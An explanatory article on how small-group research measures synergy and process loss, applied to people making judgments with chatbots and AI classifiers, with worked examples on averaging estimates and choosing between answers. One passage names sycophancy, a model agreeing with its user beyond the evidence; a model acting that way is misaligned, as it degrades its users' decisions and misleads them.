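# Synergy and process loss when people and AI assistants make judgments together

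## How small-group research compares a group with its members

Small-group research is the part of social psychology that studies how a few people work on a task together. Much of it is about whether a group does better than its members would have alone. The same question comes up when a person works out an answer with a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

In an invented example, a restaurant owner has to order fish for Saturday and expects 140 guests. She describes the season, the weather and last month's bookings to a chatbot, which estimates 90. After some discussion she settles on 110, and 120 guests come. Her own guess was off by 20, the chatbot's by 30 and the joint one by 10. A week later she expects 100, the chatbot estimates 130, she settles on 115 after they discuss it, and 105 guests come. The joint estimate is again off by 10, which is better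 than the chatbot's error of 25 but worse than her own error of 5.

Whether a chatbot helps someone make a better estimate depends on what we compare their joint estimate with, and psychologists were arguing about that comparison long before chatbots existed. *Enhancing Team Performance*, a National Academies review of the field, traces some of the early interest to German educators who wanted to know whether pupils should do homework together or alone. Experiments in the 1930s seemed to favour groups, which solved more word puzzles and arithmetic problems than individuals did, and solved them faster.

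By the mid-1950s several researchers had noticed a flaw in comparing a group with a lone individual. A group of three uses three people's time and has three chances of including someone who can solve the puzzle. Suppose a share p of the population can solve it, talking neither helps nor hurts, and a group succeeds whenever it contains at least one solver. A group of r people then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^r. If p is 0.3, a lone person succeeds 30 percent of the time, a group of two 51 percent and a group of three about 66 percent. Real groups of three that succeed half the time therefore do better than a lone person but fall short of this baseline, because some of them contain a solver and still fail. Groups formed just for an experiment generally fell well below the baseline, according to the review.

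### Answers a member can prove and answers nobody can

The formula assumes that one solver is enough, which is true only if the solver can convince the others. Psychologists call this property of a task its demonstrability. *How Much Group is Necessary* (Stern, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) illustrates it by comparing a multiplication problem with an estimate. Anyone who knows that 5 times 7 is 35 can show it. Someone who believes that New York City has about 8.4 million inhabitants can rule out a guess of 200 million, since the whole United States has only around 320 million people, but has little evidence to offer colleagues who guess 6 or 7 million.

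In a judgment task, the best answer exists or will become known, but it is hard to demonstrate at the time. Estimates, diagnoses and forecasts are judgment tasks. The restaurant owner's problem is one too, because neither she nor the chatbot can prove on Thursday how many guests will come, although she will know the exact number on Sunday.

On arithmetic problems, the most capable member often determines the group's result, and the others add little. On estimates, Stern and colleagues point out, a group usually does better by taking everyone's opinion into account, for instance by averaging, than by following its most capable member alone, because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. Some members are still more accurate than others, and a group would want to give them more weight if it could tell who they were. Members can tell whom to follow on an arithmetic problem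 by checking the proof, but on an estimate they have to rely on cues such as confidence, reputation and the quality of the reasoning, any of which can mislead.

### Steiner's equation

Ivan Steiner, an American social psychologist, gave the shortfall of groups its standard form in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972):

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

Potential productivity is what the group would achieve if it made the best use of its members' knowledge, skill and time. Process loss is whatever keeps the group from achieving this, and Steiner traced it to two sources.

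Coordination losses arise when members combine their contributions badly. For example, the group may talk over the one person who had the right answer, or settle on the figure given by whoever spoke first. Brainstorming is a well-studied case. People produce more ideas, and better ones, when they work apart than when they call out ideas as a group. The psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe attribute this to blocking, meaning that nobody can come up with ideas while somebody else is talking.

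Motivation losses arise when members try less hard because others are there. Bibb Latané and colleagues named this social loafing in the 1970s, and experimenters have since seen it in rope pulling, clapping, shouting and evaluating proposals. Members loaf less when experimenters make each person's contribution identifiable.

The equation is hard to apply because researchers can't observe potential productivity directly. They have to infer it from what the members can do separately and an assumption about how the task lets them combine their contributions. For an arithmetic problem, the natural assumption is that the group can match its best member. For an estimate, the members can average their figures, pick one person's, or do something in between. Potential productivity then has no single obvious value, so two researchers with the same data can report different process losses.

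The equation also subtracts losses without adding any gains. Read literally, it treats conversation only as a source of loss and leaves out what members learn from each other while they talk. That omission matters a good deal for estimates.

### Weak synergy, strong synergy and the assembly bonus

Because potential productivity is so hard to determine, most experiments use simpler benchmarks. In a 2010 book on small groups, the psychologist James Larson distinguished weak synergy from strong synergy. A group shows weak synergy when it scores above the mean of its members' solo scores, and strong synergy when it scores above its best member, the person with the highest solo score over the whole set of questions. In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014) calculate weak synergy as the group's score minus the members' mean, and strong synergy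 as the group's score minus the best member's score. A positive result means the group showed that type of synergy.

For the restaurant owner the scores are errors, so lower is better. Over the two Saturdays she was off by 12.5 guests on average, the chatbot by 27.5 and the joint estimate by 10. The average member's error was 20. The two of them therefore achieved weak synergy by 10 guests and strong synergy by 2.5, even though she would have done better alone on the second Saturday. (Two evenings are far too few to tell skill from luck, of course.)

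Strong synergy is hard for people to reach. Meslec and colleagues asked 146 Romanian students to imagine surviving a small plane crash in the frozen north of Canada and to rank twelve items by their importance for staying alive. The students ranked the items alone and then in 48 groups of about three. An expert ranking served as the correct answer. On average, the groups scored about the same as their average member (0.2 points lower) and 5.5 points below their best member. The best members averaged 21.5.

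The researchers told some groups to agree on every item and others to find their most capable member and improve on that person's answer. The rule made no significant difference. The groups with the best average result first read how ants reinforce the trail of the ant that finds food, then devised their own rule. They still did 3.7 points worse than their best member.

The assembly bonus effect, which Barry Collins and Harold Guetzkow proposed in 1964, is an older and stricter standard than strong synergy. It requires a group to do better than any of its members and better than any combination of their separate efforts. The second requirement is harder to meet. Without any discussion, the restaurant owner could have asked the chatbot for one number and averaged it with her own guess. That would have given her 115 on both Saturdays, with errors of 5 and 10, compared with 10 and 10 for the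 joint estimates. The conversation therefore produced strong synergy but no assembly bonus.

### The dispute over 222 student groups

A dispute that began in 1989 showed how much depends on the choice of standard. Larry Michaelsen, Warren Watson and Robert Black reported on students who took a course test alone and then immediately took the same test as a group, with both scores counting towards the grade. Of 222 groups, 215 beat their best member on total score. Michaelsen and his coauthors argued that this demonstrated an assembly bonus effect, and that laboratory studies had missed it because they used strangers and artificial tasks and offered no real rewards.

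The method came out of Michaelsen's teaching, and he describes the routine in *Getting Started with Team Learning*. Students answer 18 to 20 multiple-choice questions on assigned reading, hand in their sheets, and then go through the questions again with their team, where each member has to state and defend a choice on every question. Teams have five to seven members and stay together for the whole term. Michaelsen writes that new groups avoid disagreement and rely heavily on their most competent member, while members of established groups trust each other enough to argue.

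Scott Tindale and Larson, the same Larson who later wrote the book on synergy, were unpersuaded. The journal printed their comment together with a reply and a rebuttal, as Tindale, Larson and colleagues' *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance* (1992). Tindale and Larson held that the comparison belonged at the level of the single question. A total can rise above the best member's total for a dull reason, which is that different members know different things. Here is a small made-up test with seven questions:

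| Question | Ana | Ben | Chloe | At least one member | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| 5 | wrong | right | wrong | right | right |
| 6 | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 7 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
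| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

The group gets five questions right and its best member, Ana, gets four, so this is strong synergy. But at least one member already had the right answer to every question the group got right. The others adopted Ben's right answer on question 5, but they lost a point on question 6 because they didn't adopt Chloe's. A group that adopted the right answer whenever any member had it would have scored six. Psychologists call that rule "truth wins", and by this measure the group suffered a process loss even though it beat its best member.

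Tindale and Larson used computer simulations built on the 1989 results, along with new data from similar classes, to conclude that Michaelsen's groups had very probably shown no assembly bonus and had performed much like ordinary laboratory groups. In their question-by-question analysis, groups never reached the truth-wins total. Michaelsen's side replied that Tindale and Larson had misapplied the simulation, relied on new data that were too limited to trust, and exaggerated how well laboratory groups do. Tindale and Larson stood by their position. Three years later, Mark Stasson and Scott Bradshaw also found that groups showed a bonus on total scores but none on single questions.

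Nobody in this exchange disputed that 215 of the 222 groups outscored their best member. That result is useful to a teacher, even though a group retaking a test also gets a second look at every question, which no lone student had. Tindale and Larson showed that such a result can come entirely from members filling each other's gaps, with no new insight arising in the discussion. Their method of checking does not fit judgment tasks well, because truth wins needs answers that are plainly right or wrong, and an estimate of 110 guests is neither. For estimates, researchers usually take "any combination of separate efforts" to mean the simple average of the estimates members made alone.

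### How well groups of people do

*The Task Space* is the broadest recent test of weak and strong synergy. In this experiment, 1,231 people worked on 20 laboratory tasks, each at three levels of complexity, either alone or in groups of three or six. The researchers compared every group with a random set of the same number of people who had worked alone, so the "best member" is the best of those three or six soloists, not someone in the group. Groups beat the average soloist in 93 percent of conditions and the best soloist in 26 percent.

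Group performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60 percent better, and the usual task categories explained little of this variation. In one judgment task, which used the motion of random dots, groups did no better than the best individual. In another, which tested recall of associations, they had one of the largest advantages in the experiment. A researcher who had studied only one of these tasks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about groups in general.

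Earlier studies had often found that groups made more accurate numerical estimates than their average member. The usual explanation was that groups identify their more competent members and give them more weight. *Why groups perform better than individuals at quantitative judgment tasks* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) offered a different explanation. In two experiments, people made individual estimates before and after group discussion, and their later estimates were much more accurate, an improvement called group-to-individual transfer. Once the researchers accounted for this improvement, the groups' joint estimates were no better than the unweighted average of their members' new individual estimates.

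In a follow-up on how this learning works, Stern and colleagues asked 183 students to estimate distances between European capitals. Everyone first estimated ten distances alone. Some then discussed every further distance in groups of three, others discussed only one before working alone again, and a control group worked alone throughout. Among students who kept talking, the average error of individual estimates fell from 49 percent before the first discussion to 26 percent just after it. Among those who talked once, it fell from 48 percent to 30 percent. Both improvements largely held over the remaining trials, while the control group did not improve.

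Nearly all of the gain went to the weaker members. The least accurate person in each group cut their error by 47 percentage points with continued discussion and by 33 after a single discussion, and the middle person cut theirs by 11 or 12. The most accurate person's error stayed about the same. People gained a sense of scale, such as roughly how many kilometres separate two European capitals, but got no better at judging which distances were longer.

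The follow-up also repeated the test of weighting. Members wrote down their own estimates just before each discussion, and the average of those estimates was off by 23.4 percent. The figure they then agreed on was off by 25.1 percent, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. After the first conversation, averaging the members' estimates would have been about as accurate as further discussion.

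This result calls for caution because Stern's team deliberately put people of unequal skill together where it could, which gives learning its best chance. Groups that talked were off by about 26 percent and the averaged estimates of people working alone by 32 percent, but the groups varied so much that this difference was not statistically reliable either. In a second experiment, people estimated the weights of objects, a harder task on which most people err in the same direction. The researchers found signs that these groups gave better members more weight, beyond what individuals had learned. Averaging does not remove a bias that everyone shares, so good weighting is especially useful on such a task. People can also learn more than a sense of scale. *G-I transfer in multicue judgment tasks* (2020) reports that when a judgment depends on several cues, discussion improves members' knowledge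 of how the things they are judging compare with each other.

On problems with a provable answer, groups can do better than even the best individuals. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Patrick Laughlin and colleagues asked people to work out which digit each of ten letters stood for. On each trial, the solvers proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, guessed part of the code and learned whether the guess was correct. For example, if A + B equals the two-digit number CD, then C must be 1, because two different digits add up to at most 17. A member who notices this can prove it to the rest of the group in one sentence.

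Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals, and they asked more complex questions about the code. This is strong synergy against a demanding comparison, unlike the poor results of the earlier puzzle-solving groups. Groups of two needed more trials than the larger groups. They performed the same as two people working separately, according to *Better Than Individuals*, Scientific American's report on the study of 760 students. Laughlin's team concluded that three people are necessary and sufficient to beat the best individuals on problems of this kind.

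A person with a chatbot is a group of two, so the result is discouraging, but the comparison is loose. Two students working on a code have similar knowledge and blind spots, and they share control of the answer, whereas the restaurant owner decides for herself what to order. Having one person decide may even help. Eck, Schulz-Hardt and Schultze-Gerlach cite a 2021 study by Keck and Tang in *Extending Evidence on Structured Group Decision-Making*. In that study, making one member solely responsible for the group's estimate could improve it, and Eck and colleagues ask whether the benefit comes from a better strategy or again from individual learning.

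In the distance experiments, discussion helped because the weaker members moved towards the better ones without pulling the better ones towards them. But Jennifer Wiley and a colleague found that students who argued a question through in pairs often passively accepted what their partner said, and did worse because they worked together. The corresponding failing in a language model is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with its user more than the evidence warrants.

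## Scoring a person and a language model as a two-member group

To find out whether an agreeable chatbot makes its user perform worse, we need to compare the pair's score with the scores of the person and the model working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) included only experiments with all three scores in their review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They acknowledge that this excludes tasks that a person or an AI system can manage only with the other's help.

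Researchers collect the scores in two main ways. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had the same people work alone and then with a chatbot on 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test for language models. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), who reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, report that some participants had to commit to their own answer before the chat began. Committing first gives researchers the person's own answer to the same question the pair then discusses, but it also gives the pair a second look at the question, an advantage Michaelsen's student teams also had.

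The alternative is to have different people work alone and with the AI. In a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 283 people worked alone, while 1,338 others saw an AI system's answer before giving their own. This meant nobody judged the same item twice. But the people who saw the AI's answers had no solo scores, so researchers can compare averages but can't tell whether any particular person did better with the AI.

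### One hundred questions

Suppose a person and a model each answer the same 100 questions alone, with these results:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Person wrong | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The person scores 60 alone and the model scores 70, so the model is the best member and the members' average is 65. Working through the questions together, they score 67. That is 7 points better than the person alone, which Vaccaro's team calls augmentation. It is also 2 points above the members' average, so the pair shows weak synergy. But it is 3 points below the model's score, so the pair does not show strong synergy, and the person would have scored higher by copying the model's answers.

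Weak synergy is a low standard, because a pair that always chooses one of its members' answers only has to choose better than a coin toss would. If the pair gets the 45 questions that both members got right, misses the 15 that both got wrong, and tosses a coin on the other 40, it will score 45 + 20 = 65 on average, which is the average member's score. This holds whatever the numbers, because a question that only one member gets right adds half a point to their mean score, and a coin toss picks the right answer half the time. Our pair chose correctly on 22 of the 40 questions, compared with an average of 20 for a coin toss and 25 for always following the model.

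Vaccaro and her coauthors describe an experiment that gave different results on two tasks, although the AI system was right 73 percent of the time on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and pairs 69 percent, an augmentation of 14 points, but the pairs were still 4 points worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and pairs 90 percent. A researcher who looked only at augmentation would have preferred the hotel result, because the augmentation for birds was only 9 points, but the pairs identifying birds did better than both people alone and the AI alone.

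### The selection ceiling

At least one member had the right answer to 85 of the 100 questions, so a pair that always picked a right answer when it had one would score 85. This score is the selection ceiling. It comes from applying the "truth wins" rule, from research on groups of people, to a group of two.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the source of these formulas, calls the 15 questions that only the person got right the opportunity and the 25 that only the model got right the risk. The names make sense for someone who has the model's answer and is deciding whether to replace it with the person's. The switch would correct a mistake on 15 questions and introduce one on 25.

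The ceiling is 85, which equals both the model's score plus the opportunity (70 + 15) and the person's score plus the risk (60 + 25). The better member is the one closer to the ceiling, so the most a pair can gain over its better member by choosing well is the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, which here is 15 points.

Against this ceiling the pair's process loss is 85 − 67 = 18 points. To compare pairs on different tasks, we can ask how much of the possible improvement they achieved:

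share of available gain = (pair − best member) / (selection ceiling − best member)

Always copying the best member gives a share of zero, and choosing perfectly gives 100 percent. Our pair's share is (67 − 70) / (85 − 70), or minus 20 percent. When the ceiling is close to the best member's score, small differences in the pair's score change the share a lot. If the ceiling were only two points above the best member, a pair one point below that member would have a share of minus 50 percent.

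Riedl and Weidmann calculated these shares for the Bansal experiment, in which people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was a classifier that displayed fixed answers and could not hold a conversation. Since different people worked alone and with the AI, Riedl and Weidmann had to estimate the ceiling. They counted a question as right if the AI had it right, and otherwise used the proportion of solo workers who did. All figures are percentages:

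| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Ceiling | Share of available gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7 | 84.0 | 91.2 | 96.9 | 38 |
| Beer reviews | 81.5 | 84.0 | 88.9 | 97.8 | 36 |
| LSAT questions | 58.2 | 65.0 | 69.3 | 85.5 | 21 |

On average, the pairs beat both the person alone and the AI alone on all three tasks, which is strong synergy, but they still missed most of the possible gain. They beat the AI by similar margins on beer reviews and LSAT questions, 4.9 and 4.3 points. They achieved a much smaller share of the possible gain on the LSAT questions because there was more room to improve.

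Researchers have to compare the answers question by question to find the ceiling, because the three total scores are not enough to determine it. If a person scores 60 out of 100 and a model scores 70, the ceiling could be 70, when the model is right on every question the person gets right, or as high as 100, when the person is right on all 30 questions the model gets wrong.

It would also be unfair to blame the pair for all 18 lost points, because reaching the ceiling in a judgment task would take more knowledge than the pair has. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), an experiment with 1,083 people, uses a more realistic upper bound, which is what a fully rational decision-maker could achieve with the information the person had. If our pair had no clues about which member was right on any particular question, its best policy would be to follow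 the model every time. That policy would score 70, so the process loss would be 3 points instead of 18. Real pairs usually have some clues, such as how confident each member is, so the fair figure probably lies in between, though potential productivity is as hard to determine here as it was in Steiner's equation.

### What researchers call synergy

Most work on people and AI uses "synergy" or "complementarity" only when the pair outperforms both of its members. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) describes it as performance that neither member can attain alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) formally requires the pair's error on a given set of cases to be strictly smaller than both the person's and the AI's.

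*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), a study of groups of language models, uses a slightly lower threshold for strong synergy, which a team meets if it only matches its best member. By that definition, a person who copies all of the model's answers and scores 70 qualifies despite contributing nothing. This is a good reason to require a pair to score strictly higher than its better member.

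Riedl and Weidmann define synergy differently again, as any improvement that comes from the joint process, including skill in deciding when to take the model's answer. Their main measure is the improvement over the person alone, and they use a statistical model to argue that this improvement reflects more than copying the model's answers. By that measure alone, our pair would have 7 points of synergy, but it has none by Ferrario's test.

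An earlier draft of Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's paper used "weak synergy" for any pair that beat one of its members but not both, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the paper. A reviewer objected that people also do better with Google, Word or Photoshop, and that synergy ought to benefit both sides. The published paper keeps "synergy" for beating both members and calls beating the person alone "augmentation". The draft's weak synergy was also easier to achieve than weak synergy in research on groups of people. Our pair would have reached it with a score of 62, which is better than the person but worse than a coin toss.

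The table applies four standards to the same person and model, with four possible scores for the pair:

| Standard | 62 | 67 | 70 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the person alone (augmentation) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Above the average member (weak synergy) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Equal to or above the best member | no | no | yes | yes |
| Above the best member (strong synergy) | no | no | no | yes |

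A pair can meet any of these standards and still perform poorly. Ferrario and colleagues point out that an unskilled person and an inaccurate AI can achieve complementarity if they do better together than either does alone. The test also doesn't measure the size of the gain or the effort it took, and researchers can apply it only once they know the right answers, so it doesn't help anyone decide whom to trust on the question at hand.

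Another of the paper's reviewers worried that average accuracy does not reflect the reason for keeping people involved in radiology or bail decisions, which is to catch rare but serious mistakes. If one of our 100 questions concerned a tumour and the rest sprains, a pair could score 3 points lower than the model and still be the better choice. Augmentation remains useful in such settings, and wherever the decision can't be left to the AI for legal, ethical or safety reasons.

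### How the measurements go wrong

The score most often left out is the model's own. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) collected 1,955 results, of which only 171 came with a test of the AI alone. Without that test, our pair looks successful because the person's score rose from 60 to 67, and we can't see that copying the model would have given 70.

Researchers who test the model alone have to decide how to prompt it. They might paste in the full question with a few solved examples, while a user might type half of it from memory or ask only about the part they find difficult. Chang and colleagues found that a model's accuracy when tested alone did not predict how accurate people were when they worked with it. If our model scores 70 with the researchers' prompt but would score only 62 with users' prompts, the pair's 67 is below the first score and above the second.

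The right comparison depends on the decision, and a study could report both. A company that could run the model automatically, with a carefully written prompt, should compare the pair with 70. Someone who wants to know whether the person added anything to the replies they actually got should compare the pair with 62. Riedl and Weidmann chose the researchers' version for their tests of copying because users' own prompts may already reflect their skill at working with an AI.

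Choosing the best member after seeing the scores biases the comparison against the pair. If a person and a model would each get 65 percent right in the long run, chance will still move each score by about 5 points on any set of 100 questions. If these variations are independent, the higher score will average between 67 and 68 percent on 100 questions and about 71 percent on 20. A pair that would get 66 percent right in the long run is better than either member, but on average it will score below the member that happened to do better on the test.

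*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) makes this type of comparison. It compares the accuracy of each participant's final answers with their initial accuracy or the AI's, whichever is higher. Every AI in the analysis was 66 percent accurate, so luck mainly affects the person's score. The bias is smaller than it would be if both scores were uncertain, but it still raises the benchmark.

The same doubt applies to our own example. The model's 10-point lead comes from the 40 questions that only one of the two got right, 25 by the model and 15 by the person. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 15 percent of the time. A simple remedy is to identify the better member on half of the questions and make the comparison on the other half. This is also closer to the position of a real user, who has to decide whom to follow before seeing the results.

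An average over many people can show synergy that occurred in no individual pair. Suppose an expert who scores 80 alone and a novice who scores 40 alone both use a model that scores 70. The expert ignores the model and still scores 80, while the novice copies it and scores 70. The pairs average 75, which is higher than both the model's score and the people's average of 60 alone, although neither pair beat its better member. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a study of people who manage stock with help from a language model, calls this a selection effect and separates it from gains within individual pairs. Its method gives a minimum for the share of people who gained but cannot identify them.

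The questions in an experiment are a sample, just as the participants are. Researchers usually allow for the chance that other participants would have done better or worse, but many treat their questions as the whole task. The Bansal experiment had more than a thousand people working with the AI but only 20 LSAT questions, 7 of which the AI got wrong. Riedl and Weidmann tested whether the pairs' advantage over their best member would survive a different choice of questions. It did for both kinds of review. For the LSAT, they estimated an advantage of 4.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from −2.1 to 9.9, so the result may be an accident of those 20 questions, and recruiting more people would not have settled this. Vaccaro's 2024 review is vulnerable to the same problem, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. Some of its experiments measured accuracy on 500 images and others on 15, and its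 method of weighting results doesn't account for this difference.

More ordinary errors can also reverse a result. Shi and colleagues scored the most common answer among several people. They found that one set of questions had about seven answers per question from people working alone and about three from people with AI help. The most common answer is more accurate when it comes from a larger group, so working alone looked better than it was. On another set, their software discarded a quarter of the solo answers because people had written "1. TRUE" instead of the required "1: TRUE". It discarded almost none from one group with AI help, whose forms prevented the mistake. The team corrected both errors before publishing.

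The selection ceiling can mislead because it assumes that a pair can only choose between the answers its members already had. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), which derives mathematical limits on what a pair can gain by combining two answers, excludes discussion that produces new ones. In conversation, a person may notice a mistake in the model's reasoning and arrive at an answer that neither of them started with. Suppose our pair does this on 5 of the 15 questions that both got wrong, and otherwise performs as before. It now scores 72, which is strong synergy, even though it is still worse than the model at choosing between the two original answers. If it solved all 15 and also chose perfectly, it would score 100, above the ceiling of 85. To tell good choices from new answers, researchers need to record what each member thought before the conversation and then score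 the pair separately on each of the four groups of questions.

With estimates, a pair can pass the ceiling without any new insight. The restaurant owner's guess was closer than the chatbot's on both Saturdays, so a pair that always picked the closer figure would have used hers and been off by 12.5 guests on average. The opportunity was two evenings and the risk was none, so the available gain was zero. Yet the joint estimates were off by only 10 on average, because her overestimate and the chatbot's underestimate partly cancelled out on the first Saturday.

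## When two imperfect judgments can beat the better one

Whether averaging her estimate with the chatbot's helps the restaurant owner in the long run depends on how far off each of them tends to be and how often they err in the same direction.

### Averaging two estimates

Suppose the owner's guesses are right on average over many Saturdays, and their errors have a standard deviation of s guests. The chatbot's guesses are also right on average, but the standard deviation of their errors is k times as large, or ks. The usual score for such estimates is the mean squared error, the average of the squared errors. For a forecaster who is right on average, this equals the square of the standard deviation, so the owner's score is s² and the chatbot's is k²s².

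If she takes the midpoint of the two guesses, its error is half the sum of their errors. When their errors are independent, the midpoint's mean squared error is

(s² + k²s²) / 4

This is smaller than her own s² if 1 + k² is less than 4, so k must be below √3, or about 1.73. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) gives the same limit as a ratio of 3 between the squared spreads.

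If her errors have a spread of 10 guests and the chatbot's have a spread of 15, the midpoint's mean squared error is (100 + 225) / 4 = 81.25, a spread of about 9 guests. She does better by averaging her estimate with the chatbot's, even though the chatbot is clearly the worse forecaster. If the chatbot's spread were 20, the midpoint's would be 11.2, and she would do better to ignore the chatbot or give it less than half the weight.

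Errors are seldom independent, though. Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, points out that forecasters often use similar data and methods, so they tend to miss in the same direction. The owner and the chatbot might both overlook a street festival. If r is the correlation between their errors, the midpoint's mean squared error becomes s²(1 + k² + 2rk) / 4. This is below s² when k² + 2rk − 3 is negative, which means that

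k < √(3 + r²) − r

| Correlation between the errors (r) | Largest k at which averaging helps |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.30 |
| 0 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

With r at 0.5, averaging with the chatbot whose spread is 15 no longer helps, because the midpoint's spread is 10.9 guests and the owner's is 10. With r at 1, averaging can't beat the better forecaster. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on error correlation for people working with models, and reports that current models don't naturally meet them on a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks.

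The formulas also assume that neither party is biased, since averaging can't remove a bias they share.

Beating the average member is much easier than beating the better one. The midpoint's mean squared error is never higher than the average of the two members' mean squared errors, whatever k and r are. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* calls it bracketing when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. If bracketing ever happens, averaging must outperform the average judge.

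### Averaging or following the expert

Many people would rather find out who is better and follow that person. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick give the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of about 50 economists on a Wall Street Journal panel in the second half of 2005. His forecasts for the next six months ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

People also underestimate how much averaging reduces error. Mannes and colleagues told 96 adults about five forecasters who predicted film attendance. The best was off by 10 people per film on average, and the others by 20, 30, 40 and 50. Sixty-seven of the adults said the average of all five forecasts would be off by 30, which would be true only if the forecasters' errors never cancelled out.

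With independent errors and spreads of 10 and 15, averaging gives the owner a lower expected squared error (81.25) than always following the better forecaster (100), so her skill at spotting the expert doesn't matter. With spreads of 10 and 20, averaging gives 125, so always following the better forecaster would be best. But if she picks the better forecaster only with probability q, her expected squared error is 100q + 400(1 − q), which is below 125 only when q is above about 92 percent. If the errors in this second case have a correlation of 0.5, averaging helps less, and she needs to pick correctly only a little more than 75 percent of the time to beat it.

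She can also give the better forecaster more weight in the average. For independent, unbiased errors, Bednarik and Schultze show that each party's best weight is inversely proportional to its mean squared error. With spreads of 10 and 15, the chatbot should get 31 percent of the weight, which reduces the joint spread to 8.3 guests. The weight doesn't have to be exact, because any weight on the chatbot up to 61 percent is better than ignoring it. Bednarik and Schultze conclude that equal weights are the safer choice when the two are close in ability or it is hard to tell who is better.

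Correlated errors leave much less room to misjudge the chatbot's weight. When r is 0.5, its best weight falls to 14 percent, and the joint spread is 9.8 guests, barely smaller than the owner's own. Any weight above 29 percent makes the joint estimate less accurate than hers alone.

### Choosing between two answers

If a person and a model disagree about whether a bone is broken, the person has to decide which of them is right, because a midpoint between yes and no is no use.

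Let p be the share of questions that only the person gets right alone, and m the share that only the model gets right. Let d1 be how often the person follows the model on the questions where only the model is right, and d0 how often the person follows it on those where only the person was right. If the pair keeps every answer its members agree on, then

pair = person alone + m × d1 − p × d0

In other words, the person gains a point for every mistake the model corrects and loses one for every right answer they give up. The model's own score is the person's score plus m minus p, so the pair beats the model when

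p(1 − d0) > m(1 − d1)

The left side is the number of correct answers the person kept against the model's advice, and the right side is the number of correct answers from the model that the person rejected.

In the 100-question example, the person alone scored 60 and the model alone scored 70. Only the person was right on 15 questions (p), and only the model was right on 25 (m). If the person follows the model on 80 percent of the m questions and 30 percent of the p questions, the pair scores 60 + 20 − 4.5 = 75.5, which is 5.5 points better than the model alone.

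Suppose instead that the person can't tell good advice from bad, so that d1 and d0 are equal. The pair then scores 60 plus 10 times the shared value of d1 and d0, which can't exceed the model's score of 70. Trusting the model more moves the pair closer to that score, but the pair can beat it only if the person can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

Being hard to mislead isn't enough for the pair to beat the model either. If the person followed the model on only 40 percent of the questions where it alone was right, the pair could at best equal the model, even if the person never gave up a right answer.

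Reducing error overlap can also help, but how much depends on the same skill. Shi and colleagues measure overlap as the share of questions both parties get wrong, minus the share expected if their errors were unrelated. In our example that is 15 percent minus 12 percent (40 percent of 30 percent), or 3 points. If the overlap fell by one point while both solo scores stayed the same, p and m would each rise by one point, and the pair's score would rise by d1 − d0, or half a point. A person with equal d1 and d0 would gain nothing from the lower overlap.

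A model that is confident mainly when it is right can separate d1 from d0. The AI systems compared in *Beyond Accuracy* were equally accurate, but their confidence tracked their accuracy to different degrees. When confidence tracked accuracy more closely, participants were more likely to beat both their own initial score and the AI's, and the gains were larger.

### Seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out the conditions for synergy from whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right in each case. They call the eight possible combinations "reliance patterns". The table shows how often each occurred when 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions from 504 video clips.

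| Person first | AI | Final answer | Reliance pattern | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | detrimental reliance | 1,126 |
| wrong | wrong | right | beneficial under-reliance | 245 |
| wrong | right | wrong | detrimental self-reliance | 251 |
| wrong | right | right | beneficial over-reliance | 827 |
| right | wrong | wrong | detrimental over-reliance | 540 |
| right | wrong | right | beneficial self-reliance | 954 |
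| right | right | wrong | detrimental under-reliance | 173 |
| right | right | right | beneficial reliance | 6,464 |

Their main theorem uses two conditions. Human Correction means that when the final answer sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more often than not. This holds in the table, because 954 is more than 251. Algorithmic Correction is the same condition for the AI, and it holds because 827 is more than 540. If the pair never changes an answer that both members gave, it beats each member alone exactly when both conditions hold.

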